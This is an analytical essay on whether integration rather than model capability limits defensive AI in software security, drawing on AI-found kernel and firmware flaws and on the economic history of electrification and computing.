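# What the history of electrification and computing suggests about how fast defensive AI is put to use

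## What does it mean to say that integration, not capability, limits defensive AI?

Defensive AI is AI that people use to prevent, detect or repair harm. In software security, this mostly means models that search programs for flaws an attacker could exploit and help repair them. Finding a flaw protects no one until the fix reaches the machines running the faulty software. Similarly, electric motors and computers raised productivity only decades after they became available, because factories and firms first had to reorganise their work. If AI follows the same course, how soon defences are in place will depend mostly on how fast organisations change, and much less on how good the models are.

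The search for flaws can itself be very quick. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Xint, suspected that the cryptographic code of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, might contain a neglected type of bug. Xint's AI tool then searched all of that code in about an hour and found a flaw, according to the flaw's website, Copy Fail. The flaw gives any ordinary user of a machine full control over it. The Linux security team received the report on 23 March 2026 and had a patch in the kernel's main code by 1 April, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*.

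Machines can remain unprotected long after a flaw is repaired in the source code. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and Google independently used AI models to find an old flaw in EDK II, the open-source code underneath most server firmware (the software that starts a machine before its operating system loads). When a server starts up over a network, EDK II reserves 504 bytes of memory for certain incoming messages and does not properly check how much it copies there. A longer message overwrites the neighbouring memory, which a skilled attacker can use to run their own code before the usual security checks begin. TianoCore, the community that maintains EDK II, merged a repair on 15 October, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. Firmware suppliers then have to take in the corrected code, and server makers have to adapt it to each family of machines,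 before data centres can install it. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reported that HPE and Supermicro had adapted it for several models, while progress at other makers varied. On 30 November, Anthropic still warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach the machines in use.

Firmware is probably among the slower things to patch, but a wait of months is not unusual. For flaws that attackers already exploit, the ratings firm Moody's put the median time to patch at 87 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*.

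### From a capable model to a protected machine

Six things have to happen before a model's ability turns into protection.

1. A model can do the task. Google used its Gemini models on EDK II. These are general models, meaning that their developer trained them for many tasks, as opposed to narrow systems for one job.
2. Defenders have access to the model. Anthropic found the EDK II flaw with an internal model that it had not released. In April 2026 it offered another, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026).
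3. People triage the results. A model's raw report is a candidate finding, a possible flaw that nobody has checked. Triage means working out whether it is real, new and serious. Anthropic brings in outside security firms for this before it tells a program's maintainers anything. Experts can disagree even about a confirmed flaw: the Linux kernel's own team scored one networking bug at 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE put it between 5.9 and 8.1, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026).
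4. Maintainers write a fix. When they release it, it becomes an upstream patch, which users of the software must still install. This stage needs a maintainer, and the networking part of EDK II had had no designated one since 2023.
5. Operators install the fix. Often a vendor has to repackage it first. The Linux networking bug had an upstream patch, yet on 29 October neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat Enterprise Linux had released a fixed kernel. After that comes the operator's own routine, which may include dependency checks, a trial on a test system, backups, approvals and a maintenance window, in the list given by SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook*.
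6. Harm falls. This doesn't follow automatically, since attackers ignore most flaws: Google's threat analysts saw exploitation of only about one in 431 of those disclosed in 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. Harm can fall before a fix is installed if operators find a stopgap, such as restricting network start-up on servers that still have the EDK II flaw. The danger can also begin before the fix is ready. The finders of that flaw had planned to keep it quiet until January 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare, but AMI, a firmware supplier, published a proposed repair in September, and anyone who read it could see which lines of code were at fault. Safety depends on the exposure window, the time between attackers being able to use a flaw and the fix running on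 the machines that need it. A slow defence may be adequate if that window is short.

"Integration" covers the work people and organisations do from triage through installation. Saying that it limits defensive AI means that speeding up this work, with everything else unchanged, would protect systems sooner than improving the models alone. If models had become twice as good on 16 October 2026, the day after TianoCore merged its repair, servers with the EDK II flaw would have been no safer unless the better models also did some of the vendors' and operators' work. But if every server maker could have adapted and shipped new firmware in a day, many of those servers could have been safe months earlier.

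The same test gives the opposite result for 2015. The faulty code dates from April 2008, and it stayed in place for some 18 years while people reviewed the project around it. For nearly all of that time, defenders lacked the ability to find the flaw, so quicker vendors would have had no fix to ship. The claim that integration is the limit can therefore apply only to the present, and if it is true now, that is because capability has improved.

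Flaws also queue, because maintainers receive many at once and have limited hours. Faster discovery can therefore lengthen the wait at triage and repair. Anthropic's stated policy, in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is to pace its reports to what maintainers "can actually absorb". That seems sensible, but it also means the number of flaws a laboratory reports is a poor measure of how many its models could find.

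### Where the economics comes in

Research on general-purpose technologies gives reason to expect slow integration. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the framework in a 1995 article. A technology is general-purpose if it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the examples.

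The last mark, follow-on invention, is the most important to the theory. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described these technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions". Electric motors cut factories' energy costs, but the larger gain came from the factory redesigns they made possible. Inventions by users then make the original technology more valuable, which gives its producers a reason to improve it, and the improvements make more redesign worthwhile. This loop can sustain growth for decades, but a buyer who changes nothing else gets only a small part of the benefit.

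Economists use two terms for what the buyer of a technology must add. Complementary investment is spending on redesign, skills, data and procedures without which the technology yields little. Co-invention is the work users do to adapt their own processes to it, a term from a 1996 study by Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein of how large companies took up networked computing. In software security, the medical-records company Epic had access to Claude Mythos but still needed its engineers' time. The model audited Epic's code and found weaknesses that the company had missed. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, then said that the company had paused hundreds of projects so that staff could work on security for about six more weeks, according to Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026). A spokeswoman said a day later that the development timetable had not changed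 since August, so the size of the disruption is unclear.

Co-invention costs some organisations much more than others. Large firms have more resources to devote to it, and firms in big cities can hire expertise more easily. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) points out that adoption also depends on the benefit, which differs from one technology to the next. It uses data on about 87,000 American business establishments in 2000. Firms in big cities were more likely to have demanding internet systems, such as software for managing the whole enterprise. Email and web browsing needed little expertise and were somewhat more common outside the big cities, where cheap communication was worth more.

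### The argument, premise by premise

Put as a series of steps, the case for expecting defence to lag runs like this:

1. General-purpose technologies pay off only after complementary investment.
2. That investment is slow.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. Defence needs complementary investment.
5. Therefore capable general models do not by themselves bring timely defence.

To say that integration limits defensive AI means only that we can't expect better models alone to put defences in place in time. AI could still transform defence eventually, or even quickly where somebody has already done the integration work.

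The argument barely needs AI to be a general-purpose technology. If defence needs complementary investment, and that investment is slow, the conclusion follows whether or not AI qualifies as one. The label gives a reason to treat electrification and computing as the right precedents, and so to expect slow investment before anyone has measured it. It helps that the argument depends so little on the label, because the label is disputed. Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI qualifies, but they call the matter open. AI might instead be a late extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, part of a broader technology of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all. Even if one of these alternatives turned out to be right, direct evidence about how long fixes take would count for as much as before.

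The premise that payoffs come "only after" complementary investment is too strong. Email is one counterexample. Fraud detection is a more awkward one because it is itself a defensive use. Banks added AI to their existing fraud checks, and Agrawal and colleagues report that detection improved with little change to the overall workflow. Some defensive uses of AI evidently fit into existing processes, so the premise about defence has to be argued case by case. Software repair looks like a harder case than fraud detection because different organisations often find the flaw, write the fix and run the machine.

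"Slow" also means different things in different fields. Economists who study productivity work in years and decades, so a six-week delay would not register in their data, but it could give an attacker ample time. The forty-year timescales of electrification should not be applied to security patches. The precedent might still show that people end up waiting for integration rather than capability, which could be true even if AI spreads faster than any technology before it.

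### Four explanations for the same delay

Slow integration is only one possible reason for protection arriving late. The models may not be good enough, defenders may lack access to them, or organisations may have too little reason to act. The EDK II flaw shows signs of all three. It went undetected for 18 years, one of the models that found it was not publicly available, and no one had been formally in charge of the faulty code since 2023. Neither this case nor any other single late fix can show whether integration is what limits defensive AI.

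If weak models are the main problem, most failures will occur at the start of the chain. Attackers will keep using flaws that defenders' models searched for and missed, and triage teams will reject most candidate findings as false. Each new generation of models should also visibly improve protection for organisations that changed nothing else.

If restricted access were the limit instead, organisations with the best models would be better protected than otherwise similar ones without them, and that gap should close soon after the developer opens the model to everyone. Project Glasswing seems to be a natural experiment, though probably an imperfect one, since critical infrastructure operators are likely to differ from other organisations in staff and budget as well as in access to models.

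If an organisation has the model, the patch and the people but still does not act, the most likely explanation is weak incentives. Organisations that speed up without new tools, for example after a regulator sets a deadline or an insurer raises its premiums, would suggest this cause. If slow integration is the cause, delays will persist even among organisations that are plainly trying. The delay should grow with the number of companies a fix has to pass through, and organisations with the same model should move at different speeds depending on what they had already built, such as automated testing or an accurate inventory of their machines.

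Incentives and integration are hard to separate, as an example from medicine shows. Agrawal and colleagues use made-up but plausible payoffs to work out how a hospital would respond to an AI tool that predicts heart attacks better than doctors do. For a patient with a 15% risk, doctors and administrators both prefer to start with a cheap stress test. The more accurate tool would put some patients at 50%. Administrators would rather send those patients straight to an invasive procedure that can both find and treat the blockage, while doctors would still want the stress test first. Administrators who foresee this conflict might decline the tool, so better prediction can make adoption harder. One could call this an incentive problem, since the two groups weigh the costs differently, or an integration problem, since the remedy may be to change the billing rules, the liability rules and who makes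 which decisions.

How quickly organisations respond when delay suddenly becomes expensive partly shows whether they lacked the incentive or the ability to move faster. Some will start installing fixes within weeks, and it is fair to conclude that they could have done so all along. Others will spend the money and still need a year or two to get faster, because the work itself limits them.

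## Why did electric motors take decades to change factories and armed forces?

Electrification is probably the best-known precedent for slow integration. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the case in an article comparing electric motors with computers. In 1899, twenty years after the light bulb, 3% of American homes and 8% of city homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. It took roughly two more decades for half of homes to have electric lighting and for motors to supply half of factory power. Factory productivity began rising rapidly in the 1920s, about forty years after manufacturers first used a motor to drive a machine.

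### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts" that hung from the ceiling and ran the full length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. All the shafting turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and by estimates from the time it consumed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop work in a whole room or the whole factory. Owners also built factories with many floors to keep machines close to the engine, according to a retelling of David's argument by History News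 Network.

Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, both through shafts and belts. The electricity came from a dam upriver, so the mill could use distant water power, but the work inside the building went on much as before.

Under group drive, which spread during the 1890s, each set of machines had its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to run perhaps 40 separate shops. A manager could shut one shop while the others kept running, or run one overtime without turning the shafts in the rest. Group drive also gave architects more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward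 to supply with belts from a central shaft.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and got rid of the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others, and a faulty motor stopped only its own machine. With no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could travel anywhere in the plant and roofs could have skylights. Buildings could also be lighter, because their roofs no longer carried heavy shafting, and factories could spread out on a single floor.

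Very little of the benefit came from saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Columbia University professor F. B. Crocker told engineers in 1901 that electric drive often let factories produce 20 to 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His figures came from manufacturers' own estimates and may well be too high, but even a small part of such a gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

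Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the payoff came. The two productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1909 and 1919, the motors' share more than doubled, yet output per hour grew no faster than in the decade before. Over the next ten years, output rose 64%, while hours worked fell 5% and capital grew only 8%.

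Devine attributes the delay to the late spread of unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. This became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. The share of factory power that was electric doesn't show how far factories had reorganised, because it counts motors turning old line shafts as well as motors mounted on individual machines. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which kind of drive factories used, so Devine infers the timing from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the supply of electricity. These sources agree on the timing, but they are indirect evidence for the most important step in the explanation.

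David's evidence is statistical. He and Gavin Wright estimate that total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. TFP growth is the output growth that measured labour and capital do not explain. In *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*, they argue that the acceleration in manufacturing was large enough to contribute substantially to faster TFP growth in the whole economy. David linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing to the growth of "secondary" motors, which run machinery on power that another engine has produced, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his 1990 article.

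This link doesn't show that the motors alone produced half the gain. An industry that bought many motors may also have been putting up new buildings, buying new machine tools and hiring better engineers. That does little to weaken David's argument that these changes had to come together, but it means we can't use his estimate to work out what motors were worth without the other changes. The estimate also leaves the other half of the acceleration unexplained.

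### Why the rebuilding took so long

David attributed the slow start largely to old factories that still worked, in a passage that appears in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay published after his death. An owner who had already paid for an engine and shafts would compare the cost of running them with the full cost of building a new factory, so even a much better factory could be not yet worth building. Electricity companies therefore found it easier to sell unit drive to firms putting up new buildings. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that was still using motor-driven line shafts in 1962.

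Software security has a weaker version of this problem. Many organisations run old systems that are expensive to replace, and some are hard to repair. But defenders can use an AI model to search a program for flaws without replacing it. Old factory equipment therefore seems a better analogy for the last stages of defence, when someone has to install a fix on an ageing machine, than for finding flaws.

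The supply of electricity was also an obstacle. In 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for factories that needed a lot of power, and young electricity companies often couldn't supply enough. Alternating current later made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines made it cheaper to generate. Factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity in 1909, but by 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of it. Small firms gained the most, since many couldn't have afforded their own power plant.

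This cause has little counterpart in software. A model can reach any office with an internet connection. Developers can restrict access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but lifting a restriction is much quicker than building a power network. Heavy use can also be expensive.

Know-how also spread slowly. Engineers argued about group drive and unit drive at technical meetings between 1895 and 1904, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still found it hard to choose between them without knowing a plant's operating conditions. Salesmen had at first promised lower coal bills, which drew buyers' attention to the least important benefit. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free. It had evidently concluded that supplying power was not enough to sell electric drive.

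A security team with a new AI model similarly has to learn which findings to trust, how to pass them to the people who write fixes, and which old habits to drop. Suppliers can shorten this learning period by doing some of the work for their customers, as Detroit Edison did.

The remaining cause was the need for redesign, much of which was outside the factory owner's control. Toolmakers had always built their machines to be driven by a belt. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive, and an engineer named F. B. Duncan complained that the industry needed "a complete re-design of present machine tools". A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Unit drive also required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its own machine's heaviest load. Owners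 may therefore have had good reason to wait for better tools and cheaper motors.

This is the closest parallel with software, since a server operator depends on firmware suppliers and server makers much as a factory owner depended on toolmakers. But changing code is far quicker than casting a new lathe.

Some of the delay came from the motors themselves rather than from the work of integrating them. Before 1885, direct-current motors usually had less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor that Westinghouse began selling in 1892 was smaller, cheaper and simpler than its rivals, but users couldn't vary its speed without seriously harming its performance. Manufacturers in 1890 were therefore waiting for better motors as well as better factories. If the motor of 1920 had been available in 1885, the transition would surely have been shorter. Electrification supports the view that a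 capable technology can go underused for years, but it is not a clean test of what happens when the technology is already good enough and only integration remains.

### How much of the boom was due to electricity?

Economic historians disagree about how much electricity contributed to the productivity growth of the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou examined David and Wright's account in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002). Ding and Dafoe report in *Engines of Power* (2021) that Ristuccia and Solomou's 2014 study of manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan questioned whether electrification had raised productivity.

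Comparing countries is a good way to test the theory. If motors caused the American boom, other countries that installed them should have had a similar one. German manufacturers went from getting 20% of their horsepower from electricity in 1907 to 76% in 1933, a pace close to the American one, yet they remained less productive. Ding and Dafoe attribute this to Germany's inefficient use of electrical systems. They may be right, in which case Germany is evidence that buying the technology is not enough. But if every country that fails to benefit is assumed to have failed to reorganise, no country could ever count against the theory. A proper test would need a measure of reorganisation that doesn't depend on productivity.

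Ding and Dafoe also cite a 2020 study by Petralia that is more favourable to electricity. It tracked patents instead of the amount of electricity used, and found signs of a general productivity boost. Patents may be a better measure of whether people were inventing new uses for electricity, though they are a poorer guide to what ordinary factories were running.

*Gains from factory electrification (2025)* uses records from individual North Carolina manufacturers between 1905 and 1926, and concludes that electricity substantially increased both output and productivity. Some of these firms may have benefited well before gains appeared in the national figures. The firms that electrified also moved to methods that used more capital, which fits awkwardly with David and Wright's account linking the boom to falling capital intensity across manufacturing. The two findings could both be correct, since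 a whole sector can economise on capital while some of its firms are buying machines, but they suggest different ways in which electricity benefited manufacturers.

My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it ended with a single share for electricity.

Electricity very probably mattered a good deal to the firms that reorganised around it, but it is still unclear how much of the national boom it caused.

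A separate dispute concerns the comparison with computers. When David wrote in 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity. He argued that it was too early to be disappointed, because the first memory chips and microprocessors were then about twenty years old, roughly as old as the light bulb and the first power stations were in 1900. Sceptics replied that the spread of electricity and that of computers had little in common, and David argued against them in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

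Economists had offered three explanations for the missing gains: poor measurement, exaggerated promises, and a long and costly transition. David favoured the last, but argued that all three were partly true and had a common source. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. Meanwhile, firms spend money on experiments that fail, and new products appear faster than statisticians can account for them. Enthusiasts also tend to see the distant future more clearly than the obstacles in front of them. David called this "technological presbyopia", and illustrated it with the expectations that electrical engineers had for factory electrification in the early twentieth century.

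The reply makes the comparison more plausible but harder to test. David did not claim that the gains were certain to arrive, so a long period of disappointing results could mean that the transition was unfinished or that it had failed. The comparison is most useful when it leads to specific predictions, for example that organisations building from scratch will benefit before those with a lot of old equipment.

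### Armed forces

The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe apply the same reasoning to military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate applications and by making the industry behind them more productive, and that the biggest effects come after a long delay. They add that a military will benefit more if its country has a strong civilian industry in the technology, because most of the engineers and improvements will be there.

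People at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. Magazines predicted destructive rays, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. The important uses turned out to be communications, searchlights and the control of guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

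Ding and Dafoe measure the delay by comparing when different services introduced a device, used it in war and adopted it widely. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and by 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global network. Aircraft took longer. Their radios were very ineffective in the First World War, and Germany did not fit its air force with complete sets until 1938. The British navy introduced the electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but "director firing", in which one central controller fires all the guns together, did not reach about half the battle fleet until 1914.

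These dates show a long process, though its length depends on the start and end points chosen. Ding and Dafoe's military example is the electrically powered minigun, which General Electric developed in the 1950s. It seems a doubtful example of slow adoption, since it was a new weapon and American forces were using it in Vietnam within about a decade.

The causes are clearer in the American navy's adoption of radio. The navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been masters of their ships once out of sight of land, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to that authority. The problem was at least as much one of incentives as of integration. It took outside pressure, from the First World War, several acts of Congress and a number of presidential orders, to complete the change. A shortage of skills was another obstacle. Fiske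 proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, and the United States formed one eight years later, during its war with Spain.

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia, whose electrical industry was weak and depended on foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could follow detailed Russian communications and marching orders. The Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners. A general lack of money or an old-fashioned officer corps might explain this just as well, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric ones before the war, some as good as the best foreign ones.

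The comparison doesn't fully rule out other explanations. The Russian army lost at Tannenberg, while the navy ran the submarines, and the two services may have differed in money, training and leadership. Even Russia's success with submarines, a narrower technology, depended on Germany's industrial base, which supplied the engines.

Ding and Dafoe infer that AI's most important military effects will take much longer than many analysts expect. They date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in the early 2010s, and calculate that a delay as long as electricity's could last until around the 2050s. They also conclude that armed forces will need a wide pool of competent AI engineers more than a few star researchers. They caution that one historical case can't establish a general rule, that military competition has changed since the nineteenth century, and that new technologies may now spread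 faster.

The date in the 2050s refers to a transformation of whole armed forces, so it is a poor guide to how quickly any one defensive use will be adopted. The history of military electrification includes a much quicker example. The French used searchlights to reveal Prussian forces during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other countries soon adopted them, mainly for defence. A garrison could add a searchlight without changing who gave the orders, whereas radio did change that. Using AI to search code looks more like the searchlight, and getting several companies to adapt and install a fix looks more like radio. But even searchlights needed power, and the forts of New York harbour didn't all have dynamos for theirs until 1898.

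## Why did computers pay off in some firms and not in others?

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in a book review that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for decades, but national productivity growth was still slow. David tried to explain this with his history of the electric motor.

The national figures did eventually improve. Computerworld (2004) reported a talk in which Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT, put American productivity growth at 1.4% from 1973 until the early 1990s, 2.5% in 1995 and 4.5% by 2000. Growth in any single year moves with the business cycle, so the last figure probably overstates the new trend. Brynjolfsson said economists now agreed that information technology (IT) was the most important cause of the increase. But productivity kept growing quickly in the early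 2000s, after investment in IT had collapsed. Firms may still have been learning to use what they had already bought, or something else may have been behind the growth.

Between 1990 and 1996, output per hour grew 5.7% a year in manufacturing industries that had accumulated computers rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s, while growth in the rest of manufacturing fell to 2.6%, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. But service industries, which had bought most of the computers, showed no clear gain of this kind. Statisticians have trouble measuring what a bank or a law firm produces, so some productivity gains in services may have gone unmeasured.

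Economists needed data on individual firms to explain why two companies can spend the same amount on IT and get very different results.

### Returns that grew with time

Computers looked more productive in firm-level data than in national figures. *Is Information Systems Spending Productive?*, an early study of 367 firms, estimated that a dollar of computer capital created more value than a dollar of other capital. In a later review, *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt concluded that the link between IT and productivity had appeared in firms well before national productivity surged. North Carolina's manufacturers may have had a similar head start with electricity.

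The best-known result comes from *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. From the growth of each firm's output, it subtracted what labour, computers and other capital should have contributed, given what each cost. The remainder is TFP growth. The paper then tested whether TFP growth was higher in firms whose stock of computers had grown faster. If computers earn only a normal return, there should be no such relationship, because the subtraction has already credited computers with what they cost.

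Over one year, computers earned roughly a normal return. Suppose computers account for 1% of a firm's costs and the firm expands its stock of them by 20%. A normal return would raise output by 0.2%. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt measured changes over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large, or as much as 1% in this example. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, used data on 600 firms and put the seven-year returns at two to five times the one-year returns.

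Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that firms used the extra years to make large complementary investments, mainly in organisation, that the data may have missed. This is plausible, but five to seven years is the length of the comparison they chose, so it doesn't tell us how long a typical firm took to reorganise. With only eight years of data, they couldn't have seen a process that took twenty years.

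Measurement error might also explain part of the pattern. Firms' records of their computers contain errors, and these matter more over one year, when the true change is small, than over seven. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is. They can't easily explain why the long-run return was so far above normal, but they might explain why the short-run return wasn't. In that case, computers could have earned high returns from the start, and the apparent delay would be partly a result of the errors.

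### Why half a change can be worth less than none

If reorganisation explains the large returns, computers should be worth more in firms that have reorganised. Economists call two changes complementary when each is worth more with the other in place.

Take an imaginary insurance office. At present, clerks fill in paper forms and a manager approves every claim. New computers alone let the clerks fill in forms faster, but the claims still wait for the manager. Reorganisation alone lets clerks approve claims themselves, but without quick access to customers' records they make more mistakes. With both, a clerk can check the record and settle the claim during the first phone call. The value of the office's yearly output might look like this:

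| | Manager approves claims | Clerks approve claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paper records | 100 | 98 |
| New computers | 102 | 120 |

The computers add 2 if the manager still approves every claim and 22 if the clerks do. If each change also costs 5 a year, computers alone leave the office with 97, reorganisation alone with 93, and the two together with 110. An owner who tries one change at a time will lose money on the first and may well give up. Factory owners faced a similar problem when they put a motor on every machine in a building laid out for line shafts.

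The table also shows why the benefit of computers may not be a single number. Suppose half of the offices with computers have reorganised, and none of those without computers have. The offices with computers will then produce 111 on average, 11 more than the others. A study that ignored organisation would report 11 as the benefit of computers, although no office in the table gains that amount from buying them.

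In a 2002 article, Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used detailed data on large American firms to study IT alongside new products and services and a reorganisation of work that gave staff more authority to make decisions. Firms tended to adopt all three together, and the combination was associated with higher productivity. These firms also employed more skilled workers, and IT was more strongly linked to demand for skills in firms that had reorganised. Agrawal and colleagues cite the article as evidence that the benefits of IT take several years to appear, because new processes are hard to develop.

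### Did reorganisation cause the gains?

Well-run firms may be more likely to make both changes, and may also produce more for other reasons. The same four numbers could then arise even if computers and reorganisation didn't help each other at all. Suppose that computers always add 2, that reorganisation always subtracts 2, and that the best managers produce an extra 20 whatever they do. If only those managers make both changes, the offices with both will still produce 120. A badly run office that copied them would still produce 100, the same as before.

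In the early study of 367 firms, the return on computers was highest in companies that already had high profits relative to their shareholders' equity. Good firms may get more out of computers, or some of the measured return may come from those firms' other strengths.

In a 1994 paper, *Information Technology as a Factor of Production*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt gave each firm its own baseline, so that a firm that had always been more productive than its rivals no longer counted as evidence that computers pay off. They concluded that lasting differences between firms might account for as much as half of the measured benefit of computers. The rest was positive and statistically significant. This correction may go too far, because if a firm had long been organised in a way that suits computers, its baseline would absorb some of the advantage that the theory is about.

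Measuring changes within firms, as the 2003 study did, also removes differences between firms that stay constant, but not those that change. A new chief executive might buy computers, replace weak managers and drop bad products in the same few years, and a firm might buy computers because it already expects to grow. These problems get worse over longer periods. Over seven years, a firm has more time to reorganise around its computers, but other things about it are also more likely to change.

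This objection applies more strongly to the 2002 article, because its information about how firms organised work came from a survey at one point in time. The survey could show that some firms had both computers and decentralised work, but not what happened as a firm decentralised. Firms' adopting the changes together suggests that the changes help each other, since managers who know this will tend to make both, but managers who follow fashion will also tend to make both.

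*Organizational Redesign, Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* (Dostie and Jayaraman, 2010) found a productivity gain from computer use that was not statistically different from zero. It used a large, nationally representative sample of workplaces and corrected for differences between them that the data didn't record. One of its two methods looked at changes from one period to the next, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt also found the smallest gains over short periods. The samples differ too, since a representative one includes many small workplaces, which may have fewer resources to reorganise than large firms. The two sets of results therefore aren't necessarily in conflict, but this one is still evidence against the view that computers reliably pay off.

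Hospitals may provide better evidence about cause, because their results varied with the local supply of health IT workers, which managers don't control. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2014 study of electronic medical records by David Dranove and others. Hospitals in cities with many health IT workers were more likely to cut their costs after adopting the records, though the savings took several years to appear. Where such workers were scarce, hospitals still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. Cities with many IT workers surely differ from other places in other ways, so this isn't an experiment either, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole pattern to good management.

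What a firm changes around its computers probably affects how much it gets from them, but the size of that effect is much less certain. Technology buyers also risk something worse than slow gains, since some of the hospitals that adopted it spent the money and were still worse off six years later.

### The internet: who adopted what

The data on American business establishments mentioned earlier, from a study by Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein, cover a single year. They show which establishments had adopted which uses of the internet by then, but not how fast those uses spread. So we can't tell from them whether simple uses spread quickly among businesses while uses that required new processes spread slowly, as people sometimes say.

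What they do show is more interesting than a contest between simple and complex. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein sorted internet uses by how much expertise they required and by whether they connected an establishment with the outside world. Agrawal and colleagues, who include one of the original researchers, return to the results, which look like this:

| | Communication within an establishment | Communication between establishments |
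|---|---|---|
| Little expertise needed | Internal web pages: no consistent difference between large and small places | Email and web browsing: more common in less populated areas |
| Much expertise needed | Software for managing the enterprise or its customers: more common in big cities | Online transactions with other firms or customers: no consistent difference |

Big cities' advantage in expertise and the greater value of cheap communication elsewhere explain the two cells where location mattered. Online transactions involve both, and the two effects seem to cancel out. Internal web pages involve little of either. The explanation fits all four cells, but location made little difference in two of them, and many other theories could explain that.

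A firm's relationship with its sales agents, as well as its expertise, could affect how hard co-invention was. According to research by Forman and Anne Gron that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, insurers adopted the internet faster if they were vertically integrated with the agents who sold their policies. Other insurers could pay for an online system that brought in customers, only for an independent agent to sell those customers a competitor's policy. To benefit from the technology, these insurers had to prevent this as well as install the system.

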